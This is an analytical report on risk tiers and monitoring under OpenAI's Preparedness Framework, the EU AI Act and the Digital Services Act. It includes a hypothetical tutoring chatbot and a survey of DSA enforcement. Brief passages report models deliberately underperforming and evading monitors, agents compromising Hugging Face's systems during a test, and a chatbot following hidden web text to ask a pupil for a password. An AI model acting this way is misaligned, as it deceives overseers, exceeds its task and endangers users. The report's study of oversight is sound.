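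Outside tests mostly support the rating. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, built a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that both Astra models compromised the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI concluded that the models could compromise a more secure network without human help, which is close to what OpenAI's threshold describes. However, the network had no active defenders, a setup error gave the models extra starting access, and AISI had switched off the cyber safeguards. The test therefore measured the models' ability rather than the risk from the public service.

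Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports more mixed results. On tasks involving real software and hardware, the model had a 39% success rate on hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any of the hardest set. This is compatible with the rating because OpenAI's threshold requires success against "many" systems rather than all of them. A threshold worded this way can leave much to the judgement of the company that applies it.

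Tiers based on capability miss harms that need no exceptional ability. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* leaves persuasion to usage rules and investigations of misuse, outside the framework. The flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update would not have raised the model's tier.

A company can also change its own tiers. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI, which revised its framework in April 2025, would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. Its earlier limit had been "medium risk". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the revision, said the framework was not much of a commitment and noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. OpenAI worked out much of that response only when Astra approached the threshold.

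A provider that wants a lower tier can manipulate the tests by making only a half-hearted attempt to bring out a model's abilities. A model might also underperform deliberately. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do so, the model could evade the company's monitors. OpenAI has found this only under instruction, but it makes tiers less reliable when they depend on a model performing in good faith on a test.

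### Training compute

The AI Act uses training compute as a measure of capability because it is simple enough to apply to every company. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual calculations such as additions and multiplications). The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will be met. The provider may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold as having systemic risk.

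A common estimate of a typical language model's training compute is 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and *D* is the number of training tokens (short pieces of text). A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. Two trillion more tokens would raise the total to 1.02 × 10²⁵.

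Providers can calculate training compute before training begins, which is an advantage when using it to assign risk tiers. But better training methods let newer models match the abilities of older ones with less compute, so a model below a compute threshold may be more capable than one above it. Training compute also excludes the computing power a model uses to reason about each answer, which can improve its performance considerably.

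A provider could stop training just short of the threshold or leave some training stages out of its compute total. The Act limits the second tactic, since its recitals include fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data in the total, along with the main training run. A more basic problem for monitoring is that training compute does not change when a model gains users or tools, so it can determine whether a provider has to monitor a model but not how to adjust the monitoring later.

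### Testing for harm as well as ability

In a study for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, Vanschoren argues that high capability is not the same as high risk. He proposes a dual trigger that considers both a model's general capabilities and its results on safety benchmarks, which are standard tests of harmful behaviour such as helping with a cyberattack. Many models failed more than 10% of the time on one of these benchmarks, AI Luminate. The study does not represent the Commission's position.

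Vanschoren proposes testing in two steps to save money. Every general-purpose model would get inexpensive capability tests and quick checks for manipulation and loss of control. Models that crossed a capability threshold, or that companies meant to use in sensitive areas such as medical diagnosis, would then get the more expensive safety tests.

Vanschoren wants to find models of modest general ability that are dangerous in a particular way, such as a weak model that gives useful help with cyberattacks. But the first step would usually exempt such a model from the test that could expose it, unless the quick checks flagged it or a company intended it for a sensitive area. The scheme would work only with a low capability threshold, which would reduce the savings.

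Safety benchmarks are also immature, particularly for manipulation and loss of control. Providers can train models to do well on published questions, so AI Luminate keeps some of its questions private. Vanschoren suggests updating safety benchmarks every six months, as has been proposed for capability benchmarks, but he still sees a need for human testers and monitoring after release.

### Number of users

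Some harms become serious only because many people use the same model. A slight political slant in a chatbot's answers hardly matters if a thousand people see it, but it could affect an election if millions do. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a companion study for the JRC, proposes measuring this scale by a model's reach, the number of people who interact with it directly. The count excludes people who only read an AI-written article, because otherwise it would include almost every internet user.

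The AI Act already takes a model's reach into account. Under Annex XIII, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Commission must also consider the number of registered end users, but the annex sets no figure for them. The DSA also uses a threshold, but it counts the users of a service rather than a model.

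Under the proposal, whoever gives people access to a model would report monthly figures to the authority:

- the number of registered users who sent it more than a set number of requests;
- the number of internet addresses that did so without registration;
- the number of customers who did so through an API, a connection that lets other software use the model.

A single API customer may run an app with a million users, so the app's operator would also report its own users. The authority would then add up the figures for each model. Röttger and colleagues expect reporting to begin at thousands of users per company and to cover hundreds of companies. They expect reach to count towards systemic risk only at millions of users per model. They recommend collecting data for several months before setting either threshold, because little public information exists.

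They accept that reach alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. They argue that harms from wide use are less severe than those from dangerous capabilities but are "almost certainly materialising right now". A user count also doesn't measure what people use a model for. For example, a hospital that relies on a model for a few hundred decisions adds less to the model's reach than a popular joke generator does.

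Röttger and colleagues reject public indicators such as downloads and social media mentions, partly because some are easy to inflate. Company reports would be harder, though still possible, to manipulate. The proposal counts users of each specific model, so a provider could stay below the trigger by spreading its customers over several slightly different versions. An authority could prevent this by counting the users of closely related versions together.

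### Observed incidents

Incidents are the only basis for setting the level of monitoring that reflects harm a system has actually caused. They can also lead a company to tighten its monitoring quickly. In 2026, OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face's systems during a cyber test. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and expanded its monitoring. It later used the hardest tasks from that test to check whether its models would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the assigned work.

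If a system's risk tier depends on reported incidents, the tier rises only after someone has been harmed, and a new system starts with no incidents, however risky it is. Raw incident totals also mislead because they ignore the number of users. If a service with 10 million users has 20 reported incidents and one with 10,000 users has two, the smaller service's incident rate per user is 100 times higher.

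Basing tiers on reported incidents creates worse incentives than any other basis, because a provider that looks carefully for incidents will find more of them and could end up in a higher tier than a careless competitor. Regulators could reduce this problem by raising a provider's tier for failing to report an incident rather than for reporting one.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a small company builds a tutoring chatbot on another company's model. The model took 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and its provider rates it below High in every category. The chatbot starts by explaining homework to 20,000 people who study at home. It grows to 3 million monthly users, then gains web access, and finally the ability to act for users, such as by emailing a teacher or booking a lesson. All the numbers are illustrative, including a trigger of 1 million users.

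| Basis | Launch | 3 million users | Web access | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Limited risk | Limited risk | Limited risk | Limited risk |
| Capability | Below High | Below High | Below High | Below High |
| Training compute | Above threshold | Above threshold | Above threshold | Above threshold |
| Number of users | Below trigger | Above trigger | Above trigger | Above trigger |
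| Incidents | None | None | One near miss | One harmful incident |

In the near miss, text hidden on a web page makes the chatbot ask a pupil for a password, but the pupil does not give it. In the harmful incident, the chatbot emails a pupil's private essay to the whole class.

Three of the bases never change. Training compute gives the highest possible tier from the start, but the resulting duties fall on the model's provider, not on the tutoring company. The number of users changes, but not in response to the new tools, and the incident record changes only after something has gone wrong. If schools started using the chatbot to score exams, it would become high-risk under the AI Act without any technical change.

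The company therefore needs its own trigger, based on what the chatbot can do without a person's approval. If each user has ten conversations a month, a model might check the conversations and staff might read the ones it flags.

| Stage | Share checked | Review interval | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 1% of all conversations (2,000 a month) | Monthly | A manager decides within a week |
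| 3 million users | 1% of all conversations (300,000 a month) | Daily | A safety lead decides within a day |
| Web access | Also 10% of conversations that use the web (300,000 of 3 million) | Daily | Staff on call can switch off browsing within an hour |
| Power to act | Also every conversation with an action (300,000 a month) | Before each action | The monitor pauses the action and staff decide within 15 minutes |

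The sampling rate depends on how many cases of a harm the company is prepared to miss. If a random sample of *n* conversations contains no cases, the rule of three puts the harm's frequency below about 3/*n*. If the sample is a small share *r* of the month's *N* conversations, then *n* = *rN*, and the number of cases that month is below about *N* × 3/(*rN*) = 3/*r*, whatever the value of *N*. A 1% sample with no cases could therefore miss up to about 300 cases a month, both at launch and at 3 million users, while a 10% sample could miss up to about 30. This assumes that the checking model recognises every case in the sample.

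Growth has more effect on the review interval. A fault that affects one conversation in 10,000 produces about 20 cases a month at launch but 100 a day at 3 million users. If the company still reviewed its results monthly, it might not notice the fault until 3,000 conversations had gone wrong.

Sampling is too weak for monitoring actions because an action such as sending an email can't be undone. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about Astra, whose monitors cover all tool use and can stop a task, but it warns that the monitors will sometimes interrupt legitimate work. If the tutoring company's monitor paused 1% of the conversations with actions, staff would have to decide 3,000 cases a month. At two minutes each, that would take 100 hours a month, and most of the alarms would probably be false.

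Rao and colleagues also list as an open question whether reviews should be scheduled or triggered by particular events. The chatbot needs scheduled reviews because pupils' questions can change gradually, without any event to trigger a review. It also needs a review before the company lets it send emails, because the company should first decide how to monitor them.

### Should tiers be fixed or movable?

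The example supports the common objection that the AI Act's categories rely on field of use, which is a poor measure of risk. Climate scientists usually treat risk as a combination of a hazard, the people or things exposed to it, and their vulnerability, and some add the response available to limit the damage. For the chatbot, the hazard might be a wrong action, the exposure its 3 million users, the vulnerability their age, and the response a teacher who checks its actions. These factors interact, since a wrong action is more dangerous when the user is too young to notice it. Yet under the Act, an exam-scoring tool is likely to be high-risk even if a teacher rechecks every mark, while the chatbot that sends emails for children remains in a lower tier.

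Regulators could instead assess each system in its actual circumstances and move it between tiers as these change. This would reduce legal certainty for providers, who have to know their duties before they design logs, hire reviewers and sign contracts with schools. If the tier depended on weighing several factors, two authorities might place the same chatbot in different tiers, and every provider would have a reason to argue for the lower one. Small companies would find repeated assessments hardest to afford. Regulators could reduce these problems by publishing in advance which factors count in each field.

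Fixed categories have not provided much certainty either. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the law postponing the high-risk duties appeared on 24 July 2026, nine days before many of them were due to start. But that uncertainty came from a change in the timetable, and movable tiers would not have prevented it.

It is probably better to set a minimum level of monitoring and let the intensity vary with the risk. Article 72 already allows this, because a system's category determines whether the provider must monitor it, while the monitoring must be proportionate to the risk. The law could add a short list of events that require a new assessment, such as a serious incident or the system gaining a new power to act. That would cover changes like those in the tutoring chatbot, and providers would still know in advance what would increase their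 duties.

If services can move between tiers, there also needs to be a rule for when they move down. Otherwise, a service whose user count hovers around 1 million could change tier every month. Röttger and colleagues suggest that a company above their reporting threshold should keep reporting until it can show that it has fallen below the threshold. The same approach would suit the tutoring company, which could keep its stricter checks until several months of results justified relaxing them.

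## What must very large online platforms do about systemic risk?

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) assigns its strictest tier by number of users. Under Articles 33 to 43, once the Commission has designated a service as a very large platform or search engine, the provider must look for systemic risks at least once a year, reduce the ones it finds, pay an independent auditor to check its compliance and publish the results.

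| Step | Who acts | When |
|---|---|---|
| Designation (Article 33) | The Commission | Duties begin four months after it notifies the provider |
| Risk assessment (34) | The provider | By the day the duties begin, then at least yearly, and before launching certain features |
| Mitigation (35) | The provider | No fixed date |
| Audit (37) | An independent auditor | At least yearly |
| Reply to the audit (37) | The provider | Within a month of receiving recommendations |
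| Data access (40) | The provider, when regulators request it | Within a reasonable period set in the request |
| Internal compliance (41) | Compliance officers and top management | All year, with a management review at least yearly |
| Publication (42) | The provider | Within three months of receiving the audit report |
| Supervisory fee (43) | The Commission charges the provider | Yearly |

### Designation

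The threshold of 45 million monthly users is about a tenth of the EU's population. The user count is an average over six months and includes everyone who sees or hears something on the service, with or without an account. Someone who uses both the app and the website should count only once where possible. If the Commission relies on information from outside the provider's regular reports, it must give the provider 10 working days to respond. A provider can't avoid designation by refusing to report its numbers.

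The Commission removes a designation only after the service has stayed below the user threshold for a whole year, so a brief dip in users doesn't end the service's duties.

Amazon and Zalando both challenged their designations in the EU's General Court, lost, and have appealed, according to *Digital Services Act*, a guide to the law and its court cases (Peers, 2026). The Commission most recently designated Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT in August 2026, so their duties start in December.

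### The four groups of risk

The systemic risks that a provider must assess under Article 34 include four groups:

- the spread of illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material or adverts for counterfeit goods;
- negative effects on fundamental rights, including privacy, freedom of expression, non-discrimination and the rights of the child;
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
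- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health and minors, and serious harm to people's physical or mental well-being.

For risks other than illegal content, the law expressly covers foreseeable effects as well as actual ones, so a provider can't wait until someone has been harmed.

The law does not define "systemic". *Unpacking “Systemic Risk” Under the EU’s Digital Service Act* (Sullivan and Pielemeier, 2023) describes a workshop on the first assessments, whose participants included the providers of 11 of the 17 platforms then designated. Some participants thought a risk was systemic if it affected a system, such as an election. Others thought it was systemic if a system, such as an algorithm that recommends posts, caused it or made it worse. Article 34 gives some support to both readings because it names causes within the service and effects on society, so a cautious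 provider would look for both kinds of risk.

For each risk, the provider must examine whether and how five features of its service contribute:

- its recommender systems, which choose what to show each user, and any other relevant algorithms;
- its content moderation;
- its terms and conditions, and how it enforces them;
- its systems for choosing and showing adverts;
- its use of data.

The platform must also consider deliberate manipulation, such as networks of fake accounts. It must take into account differences between countries and languages too, for example if its moderators work well in English but know no Maltese.

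Providers must consider how severe and how probable each risk is in their assessments. The DSA's introductory recitals suggest considering how many people a harm could affect, whether it is irreversible and how hard it would be to restore the earlier situation. But the DSA has no scoring scale, so two providers could rank the same risk differently.

### How this differs from removing illegal posts

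The DSA deals with individual illegal posts under separate rules, which also apply to small hosting services. A host avoids liability for a user's illegal post if it quickly removes or blocks the post after learning about it, for instance from a report. General awareness that people use the service to store illegal content doesn't count as knowledge.

The duties on systemic risk cover how the whole service works, including how it handles legal content. A video about loneliness, for example, is legal, and a moderator would have no reason to remove it. But on 6 November 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* described how TikTok's feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, including videos about sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission was concerned about the effect of endless repetition, especially on minors and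 vulnerable adults.

The duties on systemic risk concentrate on a platform's design, so a platform could fail to meet them even if it removed every illegal video within an hour, and a single video that moderators missed would not prove a systemic failure. Article 8 forbids regulators from ordering a platform to monitor everything its users post, but concentrating on design lets them address widespread harm without such an order.

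### When a provider must reassess

Article 34 requires an assessment every year and also before the provider deploys any function "likely to have a critical impact" on the risks. If only the annual assessment were required, a platform could launch a risky feature the day after finishing one and not have to examine its effects for almost a year. The tutoring company did a similar review before it let its chatbot send emails.

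The law doesn't define "critical impact", and the provider is the first to judge whether a change would have one. Adding live video for teenagers probably would, but changing the colour of the "like" button is very unlikely to. A provider that wanted to avoid an assessment could describe a major change as a series of small ones, though the Commission could later challenge that.

According to a European Parliament summary of the law, the yearly assessment will allow "continuous monitoring" to reduce the risks. Article 34 doesn't specify what a provider must measure between assessments, but a provider that collected no data during the year would struggle to assess its risks at the end. The provider must keep the supporting documents for at least three years. According to the recitals, these should include the underlying data and data from tests of its algorithms.

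### Choosing the measures

Under Article 35, the provider must take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures that fit the risks it has found. The article lists eleven types, including changes to a service's design, moderation, recommender systems or advertising, as well as age verification and labels on deepfakes. The provider chooses among them, but it must consider how its choice affects fundamental rights. For example, a filter that removed every post mentioning suicide might hide harmful videos, but it would also silence people asking for help.

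Other duties apply whatever the assessment finds. Under Article 38, the provider must offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling users. Under Article 39, it must maintain a public, searchable archive of adverts and keep each advert there for a year after it last appeared.

During a crisis that seriously threatens public security or health, such as a war or a pandemic, Article 36 lets the Commission require a provider to assess how it contributes to the threat and to act. The Commission can do this only if the European Board for Digital Services, a body of national regulators, recommends it. The order can last up to three months and can be extended, and the provider chooses the specific measures. The Board also publishes a yearly report on the most prominent risks and the best ways to reduce them.

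### Audits, data access and publication

The auditor checks compliance with the DSA's duties on platforms, including those on systemic risk, and with any codes of conduct the provider has joined. The provider pays for the audit, so Article 37 sets rules to protect the auditor's independence. The fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can't have sold the provider other services on the same matters in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so for the next 12. It also can't audit the same provider for more than 10 consecutive years.

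The auditor's opinion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is "positive", the auditor must recommend specific improvements and a timetable. The provider can reject a recommendation, but it must explain why and describe any alternative measures it has taken.

Each provider must also have compliance officers who are independent of the staff running the service. The head of compliance reports directly to top management and cannot be removed without its approval. Top management must approve and review the company's approach to systemic risk at least once a year.

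The Commission can demand data to check compliance and require the provider to explain how its algorithms work. So can the Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority in the country where the provider has its EU base. The Coordinator can also require the provider to give data access to researchers who want to study systemic risks or the measures against them. To qualify, researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and commit to publishing their results free of charge.

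The provider has 15 days to ask for a change to a researcher's request. It can do so only if it doesn't have the data, or if access would seriously endanger the service's security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must then suggest another way to meet the request, and the Coordinator has 15 days to decide. For data that anyone can already see on the service, researchers don't need the Coordinator's approval and may come from non-profit groups outside universities.

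The provider must send its risk assessment to regulators as soon as it is complete, but the public may wait much longer. The first assessment is due on the day the duties begin. If the first audit report arrives a year later, the provider has another three months to publish both documents, so the public might not see the assessment until 15 months after it was due. The provider can remove confidential or dangerous details from the public version if it gives regulators the full text and its reasons for removing them.

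The supervisory fee pays for the Commission's work. It rises with the number of users but can't exceed 0.05% of the provider's worldwide annual net income. A company with a net income of €10 billion would pay at most €5 million, and one that made a loss might pay nothing.

### An example: autoplay for minors

In a hypothetical example, a video platform has 60 million monthly users in the EU, 4 million of them under 18. Adults already have an autoplay feed, which starts the next video without a tap. The platform finished its yearly assessment in May and wants to offer autoplay to minors in September.

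Autoplay could greatly increase how long children watch, so the platform treats it as a feature with a critical impact and assesses it before launch. The main risks concern children's rights and well-being. Staff examine the recommender system, which would choose each video, and the advertising, which would earn the company more money if children watched for longer.

The platform has no data on how autoplay affects minors, so it uses its youngest adults as a guide. When those adults received autoplay, the share watching after midnight on a typical night rose from 10% to 15%. Among minors, the current share is 6%. If it also rose by half, to 9%, another 120,000 children would be watching after midnight. The true effect could be larger, since children may find it harder than adults to stop.

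A case against TikTok suggests that the cheapest measure, a pop-up message recommending a break, would not be enough. In February 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) reported that TikTok's screen-time tools were easy to dismiss and that its parental controls required time and skill from parents. It also reported that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night. The Commission wanted changes to the design itself, such as effective breaks and the gradual disabling of infinite scroll. These findings are not final, and *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes TikTok calling them "categorically false".

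The hypothetical platform therefore leaves autoplay off by default for minors, stops it after 30 minutes and disables it between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. It also sets a target of no more than 6.5% of minors watching after midnight. These measures work only if the platform knows who is a minor, so it has to decide how strictly to check ages. Asking for a date of birth protects privacy but is easy to cheat, while checking identity documents is more reliable but collects sensitive data about everyone.

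The platform asks users for their date of birth. By December, surveys asking users their real age suggest the share of minors watching after midnight has reached 8%. The platform should act at once, because its measures have to be effective all year. Suppose it does nothing. The following May, the auditor finds that many children have registered as adults, gives a negative opinion and recommends stronger age checks within six months.

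The platform has until June to reply. It could adopt the age checks or propose an alternative, such as turning off autoplay for accounts whose viewing habits resemble a child's, and explain why it prefers that. By August, it must publish the assessment, the measures, the audit report and its reply. It might leave out details that would help children evade the checks. University researchers could ask the Coordinator for access to viewing data to check the 8% figure.

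### Investigations and fines

The Commission can demand information, inspect a company's offices and order access to its databases and algorithms without waiting for an audit or opening formal proceedings. Once proceedings are open, it can also order temporary measures in urgent cases where users are at risk of serious damage.

If the Commission suspects a breach, it opens proceedings and sends the provider preliminary findings. The provider has at least 14 days to respond. It can also offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding instead of deciding that the provider broke the law. The hypothetical platform might, for example, commit to removing autoplay for minors altogether.

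If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine the provider up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. It can separately fine a provider up to 1% for supplying false or incomplete information. Stokel-Walker reports that TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, hoped for turnover of as much as $186 billion in 2025, at which a 6% fine would be about $11 billion. The largest fine by July 2026 was €550 million, for the online marketplace AliExpress, according to ABC News' *EU hits AliExpress with record 550M-euro fine over unsafe and counterfeit goods* (2026).

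The Commission can also impose daily penalties to force a provider to comply. Peers reads the limit as 5% of annual turnover per day, which for ByteDance would be about $9 billion. But the wording could also mean 5% of average daily turnover, or about $25 million a day. The lower figure seems more plausible, because under Peers's reading two days of penalties would exceed the maximum fine for the breach itself.

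A provider that has broken its duties on systemic risk must also produce an action plan that includes an independent audit of how it carries out the plan. The Board has a month to give its opinion, and the Commission then has another month to decide whether the plan is sufficient. In October 2026, the Commission backed such a plan from Temu, another online marketplace, after fining it €200 million (Euronews, *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan*, 2026).

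If a breach continues to cause serious harm after every other power has failed, the Commission can ask the national Coordinator to seek a court order restricting access to the platform, but it can't block the platform on its own authority. Providers can challenge fines before the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase them. Peers notes that the courts have not yet settled whether individuals can sue a platform for breaking the DSA.

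### Why the platform assesses itself first

The platform assesses its own risks first because it has the information. Only the company can compare what children watch with and without autoplay, or test a change to its recommender system before anyone else knows about it. Detailed rules from a regulator, such as a ban on autoplay for minors, would be clearer and easier to enforce, but the regulator would have to foresee each harmful feature, and companies could design around the wording.

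However, the platform may also profit from the risk it is assessing. The European Parliament and Council acknowledge in the recitals that very large services generally optimise their design for business models that often depend on advertising. The outside checks are meant to compensate for this. Auditors can see internal records, but the provider pays them. Researchers don't have that conflict of interest, but they see only the data they request. The Commission can compel a company to hand over evidence, but it must first know what to request.

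*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that TikTok had identified some of the risks in its own assessments, but the Commission found that it had not analysed them properly or set appropriate safeguards. A frank assessment can show the Commission which risks a company knew about and failed to reduce, so the company's lawyers may prefer vague language. But a vague assessment can itself breach Article 34, and the Commission can compare it with the company's internal data.

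## Have the platform duties worked?

Since 2024, the DSA's systemic-risk duties have led the largest platforms to publish more about their risks and given the Commission grounds for two large fines. Nobody has published good evidence that the duties have reduced harm. The record so far consists of three rounds of assessments and audits (published in late 2024, late 2025 and late 2026), two overviews by the European Board for Digital Services, and the Commission's enforcement cases. Most reviews of this material were written by researchers, campaigners and journalists, who had to rely largely on what the companies chose to publish.

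### What the companies published

Nineteen platforms and search engines published assessments and audits in late 2024, though some of the assessments dated from August 2023. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre at Georgetown University, reviewed this round in *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025). It called the round an important step towards transparency, but found that the documents gave no new information about the platforms' risks or whether the measures against those risks worked. Each company had chosen its own definitions and methods, and few gave specific figures.

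The institute's other main complaint was that companies wrote about what users post and neglected the design of their own platforms. Snapchat's owner, Snap, wrote seven pages about physical and mental well-being without considering how disappearing messages, or a feature that recommended adults to minors as contacts, might contribute to harm. YouTube did consider whether its design could lead to behavioural addiction in children, but it didn't say whether its time-management tools reduced that risk.

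TikTok's case is the most worrying. In its assessment, TikTok highlighted a tool for setting a daily limit on screen time, but neither the assessment nor the audit covered whether the tool worked. Documents released in US lawsuits show that TikTok's own teams expected such tools to do little about harmful use by minors. Their expectation is weaker evidence than a measurement, but it was relevant to judging the tool.

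The most detailed review of the reports published in November 2025 is *From First to Second Iteration* (2026), by Liberties and EPD, two organisations that campaign on civil liberties and democracy. They read the reports on Facebook, Instagram, Google Search, YouTube, LinkedIn, TikTok and X, but only for risks to elections and civic discourse. They graded each company on four benchmarks, using a five-point scale from "very weak" to "very strong", with "limited" in the middle.

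| Benchmark | Meta (Facebook, Instagram) | Google (Search, YouTube) | LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis of the service's own design | Weak | Weak | Limited |
| Breadth of the risks to civic discourse considered | Weak | Limited | Weak |
| Whether outsiders can judge if measures work | Very weak | Weak | Weak |
| Openness about staff and outside advice | Weak | Limited | Limited |

The reviewers found that the platforms all listed many measures but gave no baseline figures, measured outcomes or estimates of what would have happened without the measures. Companies mostly blamed "bad actors" and treated their recommender systems as neutral tools that these people misuse. Meta's reports on Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical, although influencers and young people matter more to politics on Instagram.

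The two organisations chose the benchmarks themselves, and another reader might have graded more generously. Their finding about missing figures depends less on judgement, since anyone can check whether a report contains a baseline. It also matches what the Knight-Georgetown Institute found a year earlier, which suggests that companies had learned little about measurement between the rounds.

Even where companies rate their risks, the ratings are hard to compare. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (Watolla, 2026) looked at how social media companies scored severity in their early assessments. Snapchat used three levels, Pinterest four, and Meta, TikTok, LinkedIn and X five, while Google used no scale. Many companies rate each risk twice, before and after accounting for their safeguards. Facebook rated child sexual abuse material tier 5 before safeguards and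 tier 2 after, and hate speech tier 4 before and tier 2 after. Pinterest rated illegal content a medium risk before safeguards and a low risk after.

These ratings don't show which service is safer. The drop from tier 5 to tier 2 is also Facebook's own estimate of how well its safeguards work. To check it, a regulator would need to know how often users came across such material before and after Facebook introduced a safeguard.

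The newest reports appeared in late 2026. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) compares 12 services on four topics: the Commission's guidelines on protecting minors, age checks, generative AI, and scams. Scott and Jahangir used a searchable library of the reports that their publication, Tech Policy Press, had built for use with AI assistants. The search matches exact words, so it can miss passages that use a different term, and some companies had not yet published their reports. This approach can show which topics companies now discuss, but not how well they handle them. Scott and Jahangir also note that the reports don't settle whether companies keep people safe.

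They found some improvement in coverage. Most companies now compare their child protection with the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, which they had not done the year before. Snapchat added the risks of under-13s joining and of criminals recruiting children. Google added the risks of people turning to AI when they think about suicide and of people forming unhealthy relationships with chatbots. X acknowledged that AI makes fake intimate images cheaper to produce. But it mostly discussed images made elsewhere, even though the Commission was investigating whether X's own chatbot, Grok, had generated such images.

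Figures in the 2026 reports can be hard to interpret. TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, about 70% of them automatically. Scott and Jahangir note that it was unclear whether this covered all the synthetic videos on the platform. TikTok would have labelled about 95% of them if there were 80 million, but only about a quarter if there were 300 million.

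### What the auditors concluded

The audits for 2024–25 covered 23 services, according to KPMG staff writing in Compact. Pornhub's audits are evidence that auditors aren't always lenient with the companies that pay them, which is a concern critics have raised. Pornhub refused to introduce age verification across its whole site, arguing that this would push people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Scott and Jahangir report that its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected that argument and rated the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running.

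In the first half of 2026, the Commission reached a preliminary view similar to the auditor's, that Pornhub and three other pornography sites had a serious problem because they had let visitors simply declare that they were adults. But Pornhub kept its policy after both audits, since an auditor's recommendations aren't binding.

Other audits were less thorough. TikTok's auditor did not examine whether the screen-time tool worked, and in February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that such tools on TikTok were easy to dismiss. One possible reason for the omission is that TikTok pays the auditor. Another is that the EU's rules for auditors recommend no standard definitions, methods or datasets, as the Knight-Georgetown Institute points out. Without these, even an auditor with no financial ties to TikTok would have had to decide for itself what counts as an effective screen-time tool.

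### The Board's annual overviews

The European Board for Digital Services published its first yearly overview on 18 November 2025 and dated the second 1 July 2026. Neither identifies any best practices, although the DSA calls for them. In the second, the Board lists the measures that companies reported, warns readers not to take them as "best" or even "good", and declines to judge whether any company complies with the law. Some readers missed such warnings. The Polish regulator, UKE, told the public that the 2025 overview contained "a set of effective measures" (*First report of the Digital Services Council on systemic risks*, 2025).

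Watolla, of the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin, argues in an April 2026 critique that the 2025 overview is largely descriptive. Readers can't trace most of its claims to particular sources. The Board followed the DSA's own list of risks without identifying which were most common on particular services or in particular countries, and it did not evaluate the measures. Scott (2025) similarly concluded in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* that regulators still depended on companies to flag problems.

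Watolla seems to be mistaken in criticising the Board for covering only risks that had already materialised. The sentence she quotes as evidence means that the Board was not giving an overview of materialised risks. A reader therefore learns what could go wrong on these platforms, but not how often it has.

The July overview is broader than its predecessor. It covers 23 platforms and two search engines, groups measures by type of service and draws on submissions from more than 30 outside organisations. It also includes risks that companies had not reported, if several independent experts had confirmed them. But it is still a summary. The Board quotes without comment Temu's explanation that some foreign traders may not know EU product law, and notes in a different chapter that the Commission had found Temu's assessment of illegal products inadequate.

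This restraint is defensible, because a verdict in a yearly survey could prejudge cases the Commission is still investigating. But it leaves companies with little guidance. Liberties and EPD warn that companies may take the Board's silence as a sign that small procedural improvements are enough.

### Fines and preliminary findings

By December 2026, the Commission had imposed three fines under the DSA, totalling €870 million. Not all of its cases test the duties on systemic risk, because the law also contains duties that apply whatever a company's risk assessment finds.

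| Date | Company | Result | Main ground | Tests the risk duties? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2025 | X | €120 million fine | Misleading blue ticks, a poor advert archive, barriers to researchers | No |
| February 2026 | TikTok | Preliminary finding | Addictive design | Yes |
| First half of 2026 | Meta | Preliminary finding | Children under 13 on Facebook and Instagram | Yes |
| 28 May 2026 | Temu | €200 million fine | Poor assessment of the risk of illegal products | Yes |
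| 10 July 2026 | Meta | Preliminary finding | Addictive design | Yes |
| 20 July 2026 | AliExpress | €550 million fine | Failure to assess and reduce the risk of illegal products | Yes |
| 24 July 2026 | TikTok | Preliminary finding | Unsafe accounts for minors | Probably only in part |
| 6 November 2026 | TikTok | Preliminary finding | Repetitive recommendations in the "For You" feed | Yes |

The TikTok finding of 24 July concerned settings that let children make their accounts public and have their videos recommended to strangers. It probably rests mainly on Article 28, which requires platforms open to minors to protect them and also covers smaller services. The Commission has separately preliminarily found that Meta failed to protect users from scam adverts (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*).

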